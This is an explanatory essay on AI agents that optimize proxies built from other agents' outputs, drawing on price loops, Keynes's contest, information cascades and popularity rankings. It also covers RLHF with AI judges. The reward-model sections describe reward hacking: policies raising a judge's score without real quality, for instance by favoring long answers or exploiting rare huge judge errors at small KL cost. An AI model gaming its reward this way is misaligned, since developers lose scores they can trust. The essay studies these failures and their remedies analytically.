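# AI agents that optimize against other agents' outputs instead of underlying reality

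## How an AI system's goal can be another system's output

An AI system optimizes against other agents' outputs when the quantity it pursues comes from other AI systems. That quantity may be a score from a second model, the most common answer among many samples, a popularity count, or a price built from other programs' bids. Developers settle for such quantities because what they care about, such as whether an answer is correct or a product works, is often slow, expensive or impossible to measure. The fact or quality that a signal is meant to measure is the *ground truth*, and the measurable signal that stands in for it is a *proxy*. A system that pursues a proxy can stay close to the ground truth for a long time, but it can also drift far away while the proxy keeps improving.

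### Two pricing programs on Amazon

In a well-documented case from the spring of 2011 that involved no machine learning, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 biology book, at more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he checked the two listings daily until he worked out both sellers' pricing rules.

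Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook starts at a price *b*, then after one full round it charges

*b* × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 *b*

which is growth of about 27% a round, or a doubling roughly every three days. The price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had finally looked at it, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97, in the same ratio as before. From there, another 51 rounds would have brought it back to the peak.

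Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly, while bordeebook had no copy and charged more to cover buying one if an order came in. Neither rule included what the book cost to obtain or how many people wanted it. Fifteen used copies were listed on the same page, starting at $35.54, but they had no effect on either price. If the two factors had multiplied to less than 1, the prices would have fallen towards zero and been just as uninformative to buyers.

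The pricing rule bordeebook used had no *anchor*, a part of the objective that depends on the ground truth and not on other agents' outputs. Suppose the rule had included one by giving half the weight to a fixed cost *c* and half to the old formula. The price after each round would then be 0.5*c* plus about 0.634 times the previous price, and it would settle at about 1.37*c* from any starting point. With a cost of $100, the price would end near $137 even if it began at a million dollars.

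### Keynes's newspaper contest

The two programs multiplied a price that was already on the page. People and more capable programs also try to anticipate what others will do next. The economist John Maynard Keynes described that situation in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the entrants.

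An entrant who wants the prize has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, because everyone else is working on the same problem. Keynes called this the third degree. At the first degree, the entrant picks the faces he likes best, and at the second, the faces he thinks most people like best. Keynes believed that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

So each player aims at the other players' expectations, and those expectations are partly about him. A belief can then hold itself up. If everybody expects everybody to choose face number 12, then face number 12 is the winning entry, whatever it looks like. The photographs are still there for anyone to examine, but they count only so far as entrants expect one another to go by them. (Game theorists have since written the contest down as equations.)

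Keynes gave a financial example. Suppose an investor believes that the income from an investment justifies a value of 30. That is its *fundamental value*, what an asset is worth from the income it pays, whatever others bid for it. The investor should still refuse to buy it at 25 if he expects the market to value it at 20 three months later. He has made no error about the asset, and Keynes insisted that such behaviour results from how the market is organised, not from anyone's foolishness.

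Keynes also considered the objection that a patient investor who ignores the game should win in the long run. He replied that such investors exist, and that it makes a vast difference to the market whether they or the game-players have more influence. But he thought the odds were against them, because their work is harder, they need more resources to wait out price swings, and they can expect little mercy from committees and boards if they fail in the short run. Whether prices drift away from value therefore depends on how much of the money follows fundamental value, and the contest does not prove that they must. A similar question comes up for groups of AI agents.

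### How a language model learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and adjusts to get higher rewards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its *policy*, the rule that picks an action for each temperature, is random at first, but after many trials it heats the room when the room is cold. The reward comes from a thermometer, so the thermostat can earn it only when the room is warm.

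With a language model the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training repeats a short loop. The model writes several responses to a prompt, something scores each response, and an optimizer adjusts the model's internal weights. For each response the adjustment is

change in weights ∝ (score relative to the average) × (the direction that makes this response more likely)

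so responses that score above the average become more probable and the rest less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty slows any drift, but it contains no measurement of the ground truth.

The system's goal then depends on what does the scoring. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts the sources of reward into learned models, rules that a program can check, and language models prompted to act as judges.

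A *verifiable reward* comes from a rule that a program can check. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers gets 1 if its code passes a set of tests. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, recalls that the method was first going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Verifiable rewards are subtly different from ground truth rewards, because many different correct programs can pass the same tests even when there is no single true answer to compare them with.

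No such test exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use an *AI judge*, a model that scores or ranks other models' outputs. One kind is the reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a model to score each response so that the difference between two scores predicts people's choice. If one response scores 2 points higher than the other, the prediction is that people will prefer it about 88% of the time. The other kind is an ordinary language model with instructions. In one widely used prompt that Lambert reprints, the developers tell the judge to compare two assistants' answers, ignore their length and order, and finish by choosing one or declaring a tie.

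AI judges are popular largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. The difference matters because averaging removes noise but not a *shared error*, a mistake that recurs in the same direction across judges, agents or tasks.

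Both kinds of judge give a proxy for the developers' real objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the real objective as *r*\* and the proxy as *r̃*, and define the proxy gap for a given prompt and response as *r*\* − *r̃*. Training raises *r̃* wherever it can, including where the gap is wide. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score without improving the quality it stands for, or while lowering that quality. If a judge tends to give long answers higher marks, the policy will move towards long answers, whether or not they are helpful. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it measured once people or programs start to pursue it for its own sake.

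Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if an increase in the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward. This standard is demanding. A proxy that agrees with the true reward on most responses can still fail it, because training favors responses that score well instead of sampling all responses evenly.

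Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert points out that a model that over-optimizes a proxy does get better at the proxy, even on new examples. Testing the model on more questions scored by the same judge would therefore not reveal the problem.

Verifiable rewards narrow the gap but don't close it. A model that writes 77 after a lucky guess or a made-up derivation gets the same reward as one that added correctly, a weakness that Wang and colleagues describe as a gap between outcome and process. The check is nearly perfect when the ground truth is the answer itself, but it is just another proxy when the ground truth is sound reasoning.

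### Three ways the signal can come from other systems

Some agents earn their reward by matching other agents. Keynes's contest is the pure case. The closest equivalent in AI training is the *majority-vote reward*, which pays a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples give. The code in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to a question, extracts the final result from each, finds the most common one, and gives 1 to every sample that matches it and 0 to the others. There is no answer key, so agreement stands in for correctness. This works only if the model is already good enough to produce the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the correct answer must hold a majority, but under the counting rule a plurality is enough.

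In the sum-of-primes example, if 30 of 64 samples give 77 (the correct answer), 20 give 78 (the result of counting 1 as a prime), and the other 14 give scattered answers, training strengthens 77. If 30 samples gave 78 and 20 gave 77, training would strengthen 78, and nothing in the reward would indicate the error.

Rankings can reinforce themselves when agents treat an item's position in a list, or a count of earlier choices such as downloads, citations or sales, as a measure of quality. Suppose AI agents pick software tools from a list sorted by use. Each pick raises the tool's count, which influences the next agent's pick. The list tracks quality only through picks by agents that have tried the tools themselves. If there are no such picks, the list reflects only its own earlier rankings. The extreme case is a *cascade*, in which agents follow earlier agents and stop using their own information.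 The two Amazon sellers are another example, because each new price was calculated from earlier prices without reassessing the book's value.

In the remaining arrangement, the reward is an AI judge's score, which stands for correctness or for what a careful person would think of the response. The score is connected to these through the comparisons people labelled, the instructions they wrote, and the judge's ability to recognise a mistake. This connection becomes less direct with each step away from people. A reward model trained on human choices approximates those choices. When an AI judge supplies the choices instead, Wang and colleagues describe the policy as optimizing for a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values.

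A model can also be trained on scores it gives itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes this approach for tasks that are hard to verify. The model being trained scores responses against rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and the developers train its ability to judge and its ability to answer together. People still influence the scores through the rubrics and a small set of human annotations. The developers expect the model's reasoning to make its judgments more robust, which is plausible, but a blind spot in that reasoning could then affect both the responses and their scores.

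Sometimes no human takes part in the scoring. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark, language models invent analogies and then grade one another, and the scores come only from those grades. The grades still have some connection to fact, because every analogy must consist of true statements about real subjects, and a grader that knows the subject can catch a false statement. How well this check works depends on what the graders know and whether they are wrong about the same things.

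Real systems combine these arrangements. For example, when AI judges score the entries on a leaderboard and AI agents consult it, the leaderboard is both a ranking influenced by its own past rankings and a reward produced by a model.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions. Given the two factors in the book-price example, it is certain that the prices will grow exponentially, and the effect of adding a cost is equally certain. But algebra cannot show whether real systems satisfy a model's assumptions. Eisen's case is unusual because an outsider could work out the pricing rules to several digits from the prices, which nobody can do with a language model.

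Experiments let a researcher fix the ground truth in advance. With a group of AI agents, the researcher can show some agents the others' choices, hide them from the rest, and compare the results. In a training run, the researcher can plot the proxy against the ground truth and see where they diverge. But tasks with known answers are the ones that least need a proxy. For other tasks, experimenters often use a *gold judge*, a stronger judge whose verdicts they treat as the truth, though it may make the same errors as the judge being tested. Lambert also warns that published results in this field are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings, so I would not rely heavily on any one training experiment.

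Keynes thought little could be said about market confidence from first principles, so conclusions had to rest mainly on watching actual markets. Observations of deployed AI systems have the same appeal. They show that an effect occurs outside the laboratory, with real stakes, and sometimes how large it is, but they seldom isolate its cause. The ground truth is often missing too, for the same reason that the operators used a proxy in the first place.

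Scenarios can describe how several such loops interact across an economy, which no one can test by experiment. A good scenario shows that a sequence of events is coherent and which assumptions it needs, but it provides very little evidence of how likely the sequence is. Researchers can test a remedy by adding an anchor, such as *spot checks* that compare a random sample of reports with the ground truth, and measuring whether the proxy still matches the truth. The results apply only to the policies tested, because a stronger policy, or the same one after longer training, may find a gap between the proxy and the truth that the earlier ones missed.

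## Mathematical models of agents that guess one another's guesses

Entrants in Keynes's contest care only about one another's choices, but most agents also care about the facts to some degree. An investor receives dividends as well as a resale price, and a developer can reward an AI model partly for being right and partly for agreeing with other models. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) represents this mix of incentives in a mathematical model simple enough to solve by hand.

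### A contest between accuracy and agreement

Many agents each guess an unknown quantity θ, the ground truth. Each agent has two measurements of it. All agents see the public measurement *y* and know that they share it. Only agent *i* sees the private measurement *xᵢ*, which has its own independent error. The public measurement has precision *a* and each private one has precision *b*, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error.

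Each agent pays a penalty for its squared distance from the truth, with weight 1 − *r*, and for its average squared distance from the other agents' guesses, with weight *r*. The guess that minimizes the expected penalty is

best guess = (1 − *r*) × (expected truth) + *r* × (expected average guess)

An agent with *r* = 0 would simply average its two measurements in proportion to their precision, which gives the estimate (*ay* + *bxᵢ*)/(*a* + *b*). Now suppose that *r* is positive and that all the other agents put some weight *w* on their private measurement and 1 − *w* on the public one. Private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average guess will be *w*θ + (1 − *w*)*y*. Our agent does not know θ and has to use its own estimate in its place. Its best guess then puts a weight of (1 − *r* + *rw*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*) on its private measurement. In equilibrium every agent does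 the same thing, so this expression must equal *w*, and solving for *w* gives

*w* = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

The wish to agree has the same effect on the weights as extra noise in every private measurement: *b* shrinks to *b*(1 − *r*). Morris and Shin proved that for any *r* below 1 this is the only equilibrium. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, where the private measurement is four times as precise as the public one, the results are:

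| Weight on agreement (*r*) | Weight on private measurement | Squared error of one guess | Squared error of the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The agents have the same evidence in every row, and none of them reasons incorrectly. The last column matters most to anyone who uses a group's consensus as a signal. At *r* = 0 the average guess is much better than any single guess, because the private errors cancel. At *r* = 0.9 the average is hardly better than one guess, because most of the error comes from the public measurement, which every agent uses.

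Agents lean towards the public measurement because of their beliefs about one another's beliefs. Suppose an agent's private measurement is higher than the public one. It expects the others' estimates to be lower than its own, because the public measurement is the only evidence it knows they share. Its own estimate gives its private measurement a weight of 0.80, but its guess about the average estimate gives it only 0.64. The weight falls to 0.51 at Keynes's third degree and 0.11 at the tenth. Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* that, in a wider class of economic models, a motive to match others makes people respond more to public information.

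At *r* = 1 the penalty no longer depends on the truth, and each agent's best guess is the average guess it expects. Any number is therefore an equilibrium if all the agents guess it, just as any face could win Keynes's contest. Guessing the public measurement is only one of infinitely many equilibria. The majority-vote reward is close to this case.

Any *r* below 1 gets rid of these arbitrary equilibria. If all the agents raised their guesses by 10 for no reason, each agent's best response would keep only *r* × 10 of the rise, and repeated adjustment would remove the rest. Half of it would be gone after about 7 rounds at *r* = 0.9 and after about 69 rounds at *r* = 0.99. But when *r* is only just below 1, the guesses settle near the public measurement, including its error, so they need not be accurate.

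Morris and Shin also worked out the reverse case, in which agents gain by differing from one another. These agents put too much weight on their private measurements and exaggerate their differences. So a reward for disagreement would not necessarily produce honest estimates either.

### When better public information does harm

Morris and Shin set up the agreement part of the payoff so that one agent's gain is another's loss. It cancels out over the whole population, and the agents' joint welfare depends only on how close their guesses are to the truth. The average squared error is

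(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)²) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))²

More precise private measurements always reduce this error. More precise public measurements increase it when *a*/*b* is less than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). For example, if *b* = 4 and *r* = 0.9, the error is 0.25 with no public measurement. Publishing a measurement with a precision of only 0.32 raises the error to 0.69, because the agents coordinate on it and neglect their much better private evidence. Further increases in public precision reduce the error, but it stays above 0.25 until the precision passes 3.2.

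Morris and Shin advised central bankers facing a well-informed private sector to publish more only if they were confident that their information was very precise, and many readers took the paper as an argument against openness. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the algebra but argued that it supported the opposite conclusion. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) has a maximum of 1/8, at *r* = 3/4. A small improvement in public information can therefore do harm only if the public measurement has more than eight times the error variance of a single agent's private one. Svensson considered that extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private forecaster. He also showed that a public measurement at least as precise as a private one always leaves the agents better off than no public measurement.

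Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply in the same journal issue. They pointed out that the precision needed to improve on silence, *b*(2*r* − 1), is almost as high as *b* when *r* is close to 1. They also dropped the assumption that the agents' private errors are independent. In their example, two agents' measurements share an error, as they would if both agents believed a flawed conventional wisdom. The central bank has one clean source and another with the same error.

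If the bank combines its sources, the resulting figure is more precise but repeats a mistake the agents have already made. With *r* = 0.5 and a fairly large amount of the shared error in the second source, publishing the combined figure gives an average squared error of 0.39. Publishing the clean source alone gives 0.35, even though the combined figure is twice as precise. With half as much of the shared error, which Svensson thought a more sensible benchmark, the combined figure is clearly better, at 0.20.

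In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (2007), James and Lawler later added a central bank that also acts on the economy directly, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's original conclusion. The dispute is therefore mostly about which parameter values and institutions are realistic.

With realistic numbers, public information could either help or harm AI agents. Svensson's argument relied on public information being more accurate than any individual's private information. That may well hold for a carefully run benchmark, but it is less likely to hold for a download count when the agents reading it could install the software and test it, because their private evidence would then be precise and the public evidence crude. The public evidence could plausibly be eight times as noisy in that case, though harm also requires that the agents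 care more about agreement than about accuracy.

### The two-thirds game and levels of reasoning

The equilibrium above assumes that every agent follows the chain of beliefs about beliefs to its end. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured how far people follow it. In her game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to a fixed multiple *p* of the average wins the prize. The best-known version uses *p* = 2/3.

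A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks two-thirds of it, or 33.3. A player who expects the others to reason that way picks 22.2. The next steps are 14.8 and 9.9, and a player at level *k* picks 50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, since at any higher common number a player could do better by going lower.

Nagel ran four sessions of the two-thirds game with 67 people in all, who played four rounds for a prize of about $13 a round. Nobody picked the equilibrium, 0, in the first round. The average was 36.7, so the best choice would have been about 25, and a player who picked 0 would have lost. Across her versions of the game, choices clustered around the first two levels of reasoning, and at most a tenth of players went to the third level or beyond. By the fourth round the median had fallen to between 3 and 10, depending on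 the session. But Nagel found no general increase in the depth of reasoning. Most players kept reasoning about two steps ahead, starting from the previous round's average, which kept falling.

In a refinement called the cognitive hierarchy model, a player believes that the others are a mixture of lower levels. In an example from *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025), a player at the second step believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% are at the first step. This player expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7, fairly close to the best choice in Nagel's first round.

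The two-thirds game has no ground truth. Its equilibrium of zero comes from the multiplier, much as the two pricing factors on Amazon determined whether the price of the fly book would grow without limit or shrink toward zero. When Nagel changed the multiplier to 4/3, the guesses rose, and 68% of players picked 100 in the last round. Keynes's contest corresponds to a multiplier of 1, where any common number is an equilibrium. Reasoning better in these games therefore means predicting other players better, which is no evidence of whether a player can recognise a fact.

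When a contest has a ground truth, deeper reasoning can make the guesses less accurate. In Morris and Shin's model with *r* = 0.9 and the same precisions as in the table, agents that report their honest estimates put a weight of 0.80 on their private evidence. An agent that responds to honest reporters puts 0.66 on its own evidence, one that responds to agents of that kind puts 0.55, and the next level puts 0.48. With further levels, the weight falls towards 0.29. Kader and Lee found that the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 often reasoned more levels deep than people do. If such models get much of their reward from agreement, the extra depth would lead them to put less weight on their own evidence.

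### How a cascade starts

Agents can also lose information when they aren't trying to agree. Two 1992 papers independently showed how this happens when rational people choose one after another: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, agents decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a software tool. The tool is good or bad with equal probability. Each agent gets a private signal that is right with probability *p*, here 70%. It also sees what the earlier agents did, but not their signals. An agent that finds both options equally attractive flips a coin.

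The first agent follows its signal, so every later agent can infer that signal. If the first agent adopts, a second agent with a good signal adopts too, while one with a bad signal flips a coin because the two signals cancel.

If the first two agents have adopted the tool and the third has a bad signal, the first agent's good signal cancels the third's bad one, which leaves only the second agent's choice to consider. After a first adoption, the second agent adopts with probability 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 if the tool is good, and 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 if it is bad. The odds that the tool is good are therefore 85 to 65, a probability of about 57%, so the third agent adopts despite its bad signal, as it would have with a good one.

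At this point a cascade has begun. The fourth agent knows that the third would have adopted the tool regardless of its signal, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice. It therefore has the same information from the queue as the third agent had, and it also adopts regardless of its own signal. Every later agent does the same, and no adoption after the first two adds evidence about the tool.

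We can now work out how often the whole queue is wrong. Suppose the tool is good. After two agents, the probability of a correct cascade is *p*(1 + *p*)/2 = 0.595, and that of a wrong one is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases one agent has adopted and the other has not, their choices cancel, and the third agent starts afresh as if it were the first. The final proportion of wrong cascades is therefore

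0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247

or about a quarter. The result is the same for a bad tool, by symmetry. After ten agents, fewer than one queue in 2,000 is still undecided.

An agent that ignored earlier agents' choices would be wrong 30% of the time. Watching those choices lowers the error rate a little, but the benefit stops growing almost immediately. If 100 agents recorded their signals before seeing anyone's choice and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

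The exact proportion of correct cascades depends on how agents break ties. In *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025), undecided agents follow their own signal instead of flipping a coin. Each choice before a cascade therefore reveals the agent's signal exactly, whereas a choice made by coin flip would reveal less. When signals are 70% accurate, these cascades are correct 84% of the time.

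Banerjee illustrates the loss with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A is slightly more likely to be better. Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she follows the slight initial preference and also goes to A, as do the other 98. If she had gone by her own signal, the third would have known about it and chosen B, as would the rest. Each follower makes the best choice for herself but deprives everyone behind her of evidence. Banerjee shows that, before anyone knows their place in the queue, the group may therefore prefer to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices.

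The order in which agents choose also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the first agent's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second agent copies the first and the cascade begins immediately. Everyone from the third agent on would be better off if the first agent were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second agent would then act on its own signal. For the same reason, it can help to let the best-informed agent choose late, when it may break a wrong cascade. A group of AI agents could lose this benefit if the strongest model always answers first, in view of the rest.

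Cascades are also fragile because they rest on one or two early signals. A single piece of public evidence, even one slightly weaker than an agent's private signal, is enough to make agents use their own information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public evidence on a queue of 1,000 agents whose private signals are 75% accurate. Without public evidence, the queue ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one release raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. However, very noisy public evidence released before the first choice can leave some agents worse off by making the early choices less informative.

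Total loss of information also depends on coarse choices and weak signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by the economist In Ho Lee that when agents can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one, because small differences in action reveal small differences in evidence. Wu and colleagues cite another result, that learning can succeed with certainty if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, because an agent with overwhelming evidence will eventually arrive and ignore what earlier agents chose. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of this research, treats completely blocked learning as one possible outcome among several, alongside efficient pooling of what people know.

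### A popularity ranking as an urn

The agents in a cascade draw careful inferences from what they see, but many users of a popularity ranking simply choose each item roughly in proportion to how often others have chosen it. Mathematicians model this as a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

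Suppose the balls are downloads of two tools, A and B, which start with one download each, and each new agent picks A with a probability equal to A's current share. The share changes a lot at first, then less and less as each new download becomes a smaller part of the total, and it eventually settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, whichever tool is better. An observer would see a stable ranking based on a huge number of choices, but the ranking would contain no information about quality.

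Now let a fraction *k* of the agents ignore the ranking and choose by quality. Suppose these agents pick A with probability *q*, for example 80% if A is better and their tests are fairly reliable. If A's share after *n* downloads is *s*, the next agent picks A with probability *kq* + (1 − *k*)*s*. On average the next download changes the share by

*k*(*q* − *s*) / (*n* + 1)

The gap between *s* and *q* therefore shrinks by a fraction *k*/(*n* + 1) with each download, and multiplying these reductions together makes the expected gap proportional to *n*⁻*ᵏ*. For any *k* above zero the share eventually reaches *q*. (When *k* is more than a half, ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks as *n*⁻¹ᐟ², becomes the larger part of the error.)

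With a small *k*, the ranking can converge on the truth too slowly for its users to notice. To halve the gap, the number of downloads has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*k*. That factor is 4 for *k* = 0.5, 32 for *k* = 0.2, about 1,000 for *k* = 0.1 and about a million for *k* = 0.05. Suppose A has 20% of the first 100 downloads, although the agents that test it would give it 80%. With *k* = 0.1, its expected share reaches 50% after roughly 100,000 downloads and 65% after roughly 100 million.

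Even this slow correction depends on copiers picking each tool in proportion to its downloads. Users of a ranking often favour the leader by more than its share, because it is at the top of the list or a search returns it first. Suppose copiers instead pick each tool in proportion to the square of its downloads. A tool with 10% of the downloads then gets only about 1.2% of the copiers' picks. If nobody chooses by quality, one tool eventually gets every new download.

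When some agents choose by quality, a wrong lead can still become permanent if there is a share below *q* at which the next agent's chance of picking A is lower than A's current share. Once A is below that point and the total is large, A's share cannot climb past it. Under the squared rule with *q* = 0.8, such a point exists when *k* is less than about 0.22. At *k* = 0.1, A ends up with either about 98% or about 9% of the downloads, depending on the early choices. If copiers always take the top item, A needs more agents choosing by quality to overtake B. While B leads, only those agents download A, so A's share tends to *kq*. A can't take the lead unless *kq* is more than one half, which for *q* = 0.8 means that more than 62.5% of agents must choose by quality.

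This kind of lock-in is hard to undo, whereas a cascade is fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues drew the same contrast between cascades and theories in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, including the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 work. In those theories, a bandwagon gets harder to stop the longer it runs, and a small amount of new information does not stop it. The remedy for a misleading ranking therefore depends on why agents follow it. Agents that treat popularity as evidence will respond to one good public test, but agents that pick the top item by default may never look at the test.

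### Where AI agents may not fit the assumptions

In these models, the agents' private errors are mostly independent. But AI agents often run on the same underlying model or on models trained on much the same text, so a hundred seemingly private signals may be close to one signal repeated a hundred times. Hiding the agents' choices from one another, which works well in the cascade model, would then help much less. If each agent is wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote of 100 agents is wrong less than once in 10,000 tries when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when they all make the same errors.

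The agents in the first and third models also apply the rules of probability correctly and know how accurate everyone's information is, but language models may do neither. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which language-model agents departed from this ideal in a setting much like the cascade model. An agent that trusts itself too much will sometimes break a wrong cascade, which helps the agents after it, while one that defers too readily starts cascades sooner and on weaker evidence.

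In Morris and Shin's model, the weight on agreement, *r*, is fixed and known to every agent. For a trained AI agent, it depends on the reward, and developers may not know its value. A developer may reward agreement unintentionally by using an AI judge that favours conventional answers. Trained agents may also never reach the equilibrium, since training can stop early or change their policies in ways that have little to do with best responses.

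Agents in a cascade see only what others chose, but AI agents can also publish their test results and reasoning, with almost no extra work. In the version of the model where agents see all earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary evidence always reverses a mistake. AI agents could correct mistakes the same way, but only if the published evidence is accurate and later agents read it instead of just counting the conclusions.

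In all of these models, agents get private evidence without using any resources, but a real agent has to spend computing time to test a tool or check a claim. Morris and Shin noted that when agents give their private information little weight, they also have little reason to acquire it. Once a cascade has begun, a private test does not help the agent that runs it, because the result would not change its choice. An agent trained to save computing time would therefore learn to skip the test. In the urn model, this would lower *k*, the fraction of agents that choose by quality, and the drop would be largest where agents trust the ranking most.

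## Mathematical models of scoring by fallible judges

A download count can stop reflecting a product's quality because too few agents test the product. An AI judge examines every response it scores, but it makes errors, and training favours the responses it overrates. How much this matters depends mainly on how often very large errors occur and whether different judges make the same ones.

### Selecting on a noisy score

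Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an error. The two are independent, and each has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a response scores 2, its expected quality is only 1, because quality and error vary equally and each accounts for half of the score on average. In general,

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

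This judge is unbiased because its errors average zero over all responses, but its errors on high-scoring responses tend to be positive. If a developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response will score about 3.5 on average and have a quality of about 1.8. A perfect judge would have picked one with a quality of about 2.5. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists this as one of four ways in which optimizing a metric can fail, and notes that the gap grows as the optimization gets stronger. Still, quality keeps rising with the score, so this kind of selection delivers less than the scores suggest but does no harm.

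The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the error has the same variance as before but is usually smaller and occasionally enormous, with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + *x*²)². Expected quality then depends on the score as follows:

| Score | Expected quality with normal error | Expected quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
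| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

An error above 10 now occurs about once in 5,000 responses, while a quality above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. A score of 10 therefore almost certainly comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. A developer who kept only responses with scores above 20 would do hardly better than one who picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a response's score as its quality plus the judge's error. It proves that as the developer raises the score a response must reach, the expected quality of accepted responses falls back to the average of all responses under four conditions. Quality and error must be independent, quality must have a finite mean, the error must be subexponential, and the probability that quality exceeds *x* must shrink faster than the probability that error exceeds *x*, by a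 factor of more than *x*. Being subexponential is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

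The penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent the problem. It is usually based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the new model's responses differ from the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues showed that with a heavy-tailed score, a policy can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

For example, suppose that one in *t*³ of the starting model's responses scores above *t*. A new policy acts as before, except that five of every 1,000 responses score above 1,000. Its average score rises by more than 5, at a KL divergence of about 0.07. If five in a million responses score above a million instead, the average rises just as much, but the divergence is only about 0.0001. If the scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.07 would raise the average by less than 0.4 standard deviations. Almost all of the new policy's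 responses are the same as the old one's, so their average quality barely changes. The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a chat model were close to normally distributed, and 30,000 random strings of text gave no clear sign of a heavy tail. They then used an optimizer to search for very high-scoring strings. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 and gained less than 0.03 in average score. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and a stronger policy searches much harder.

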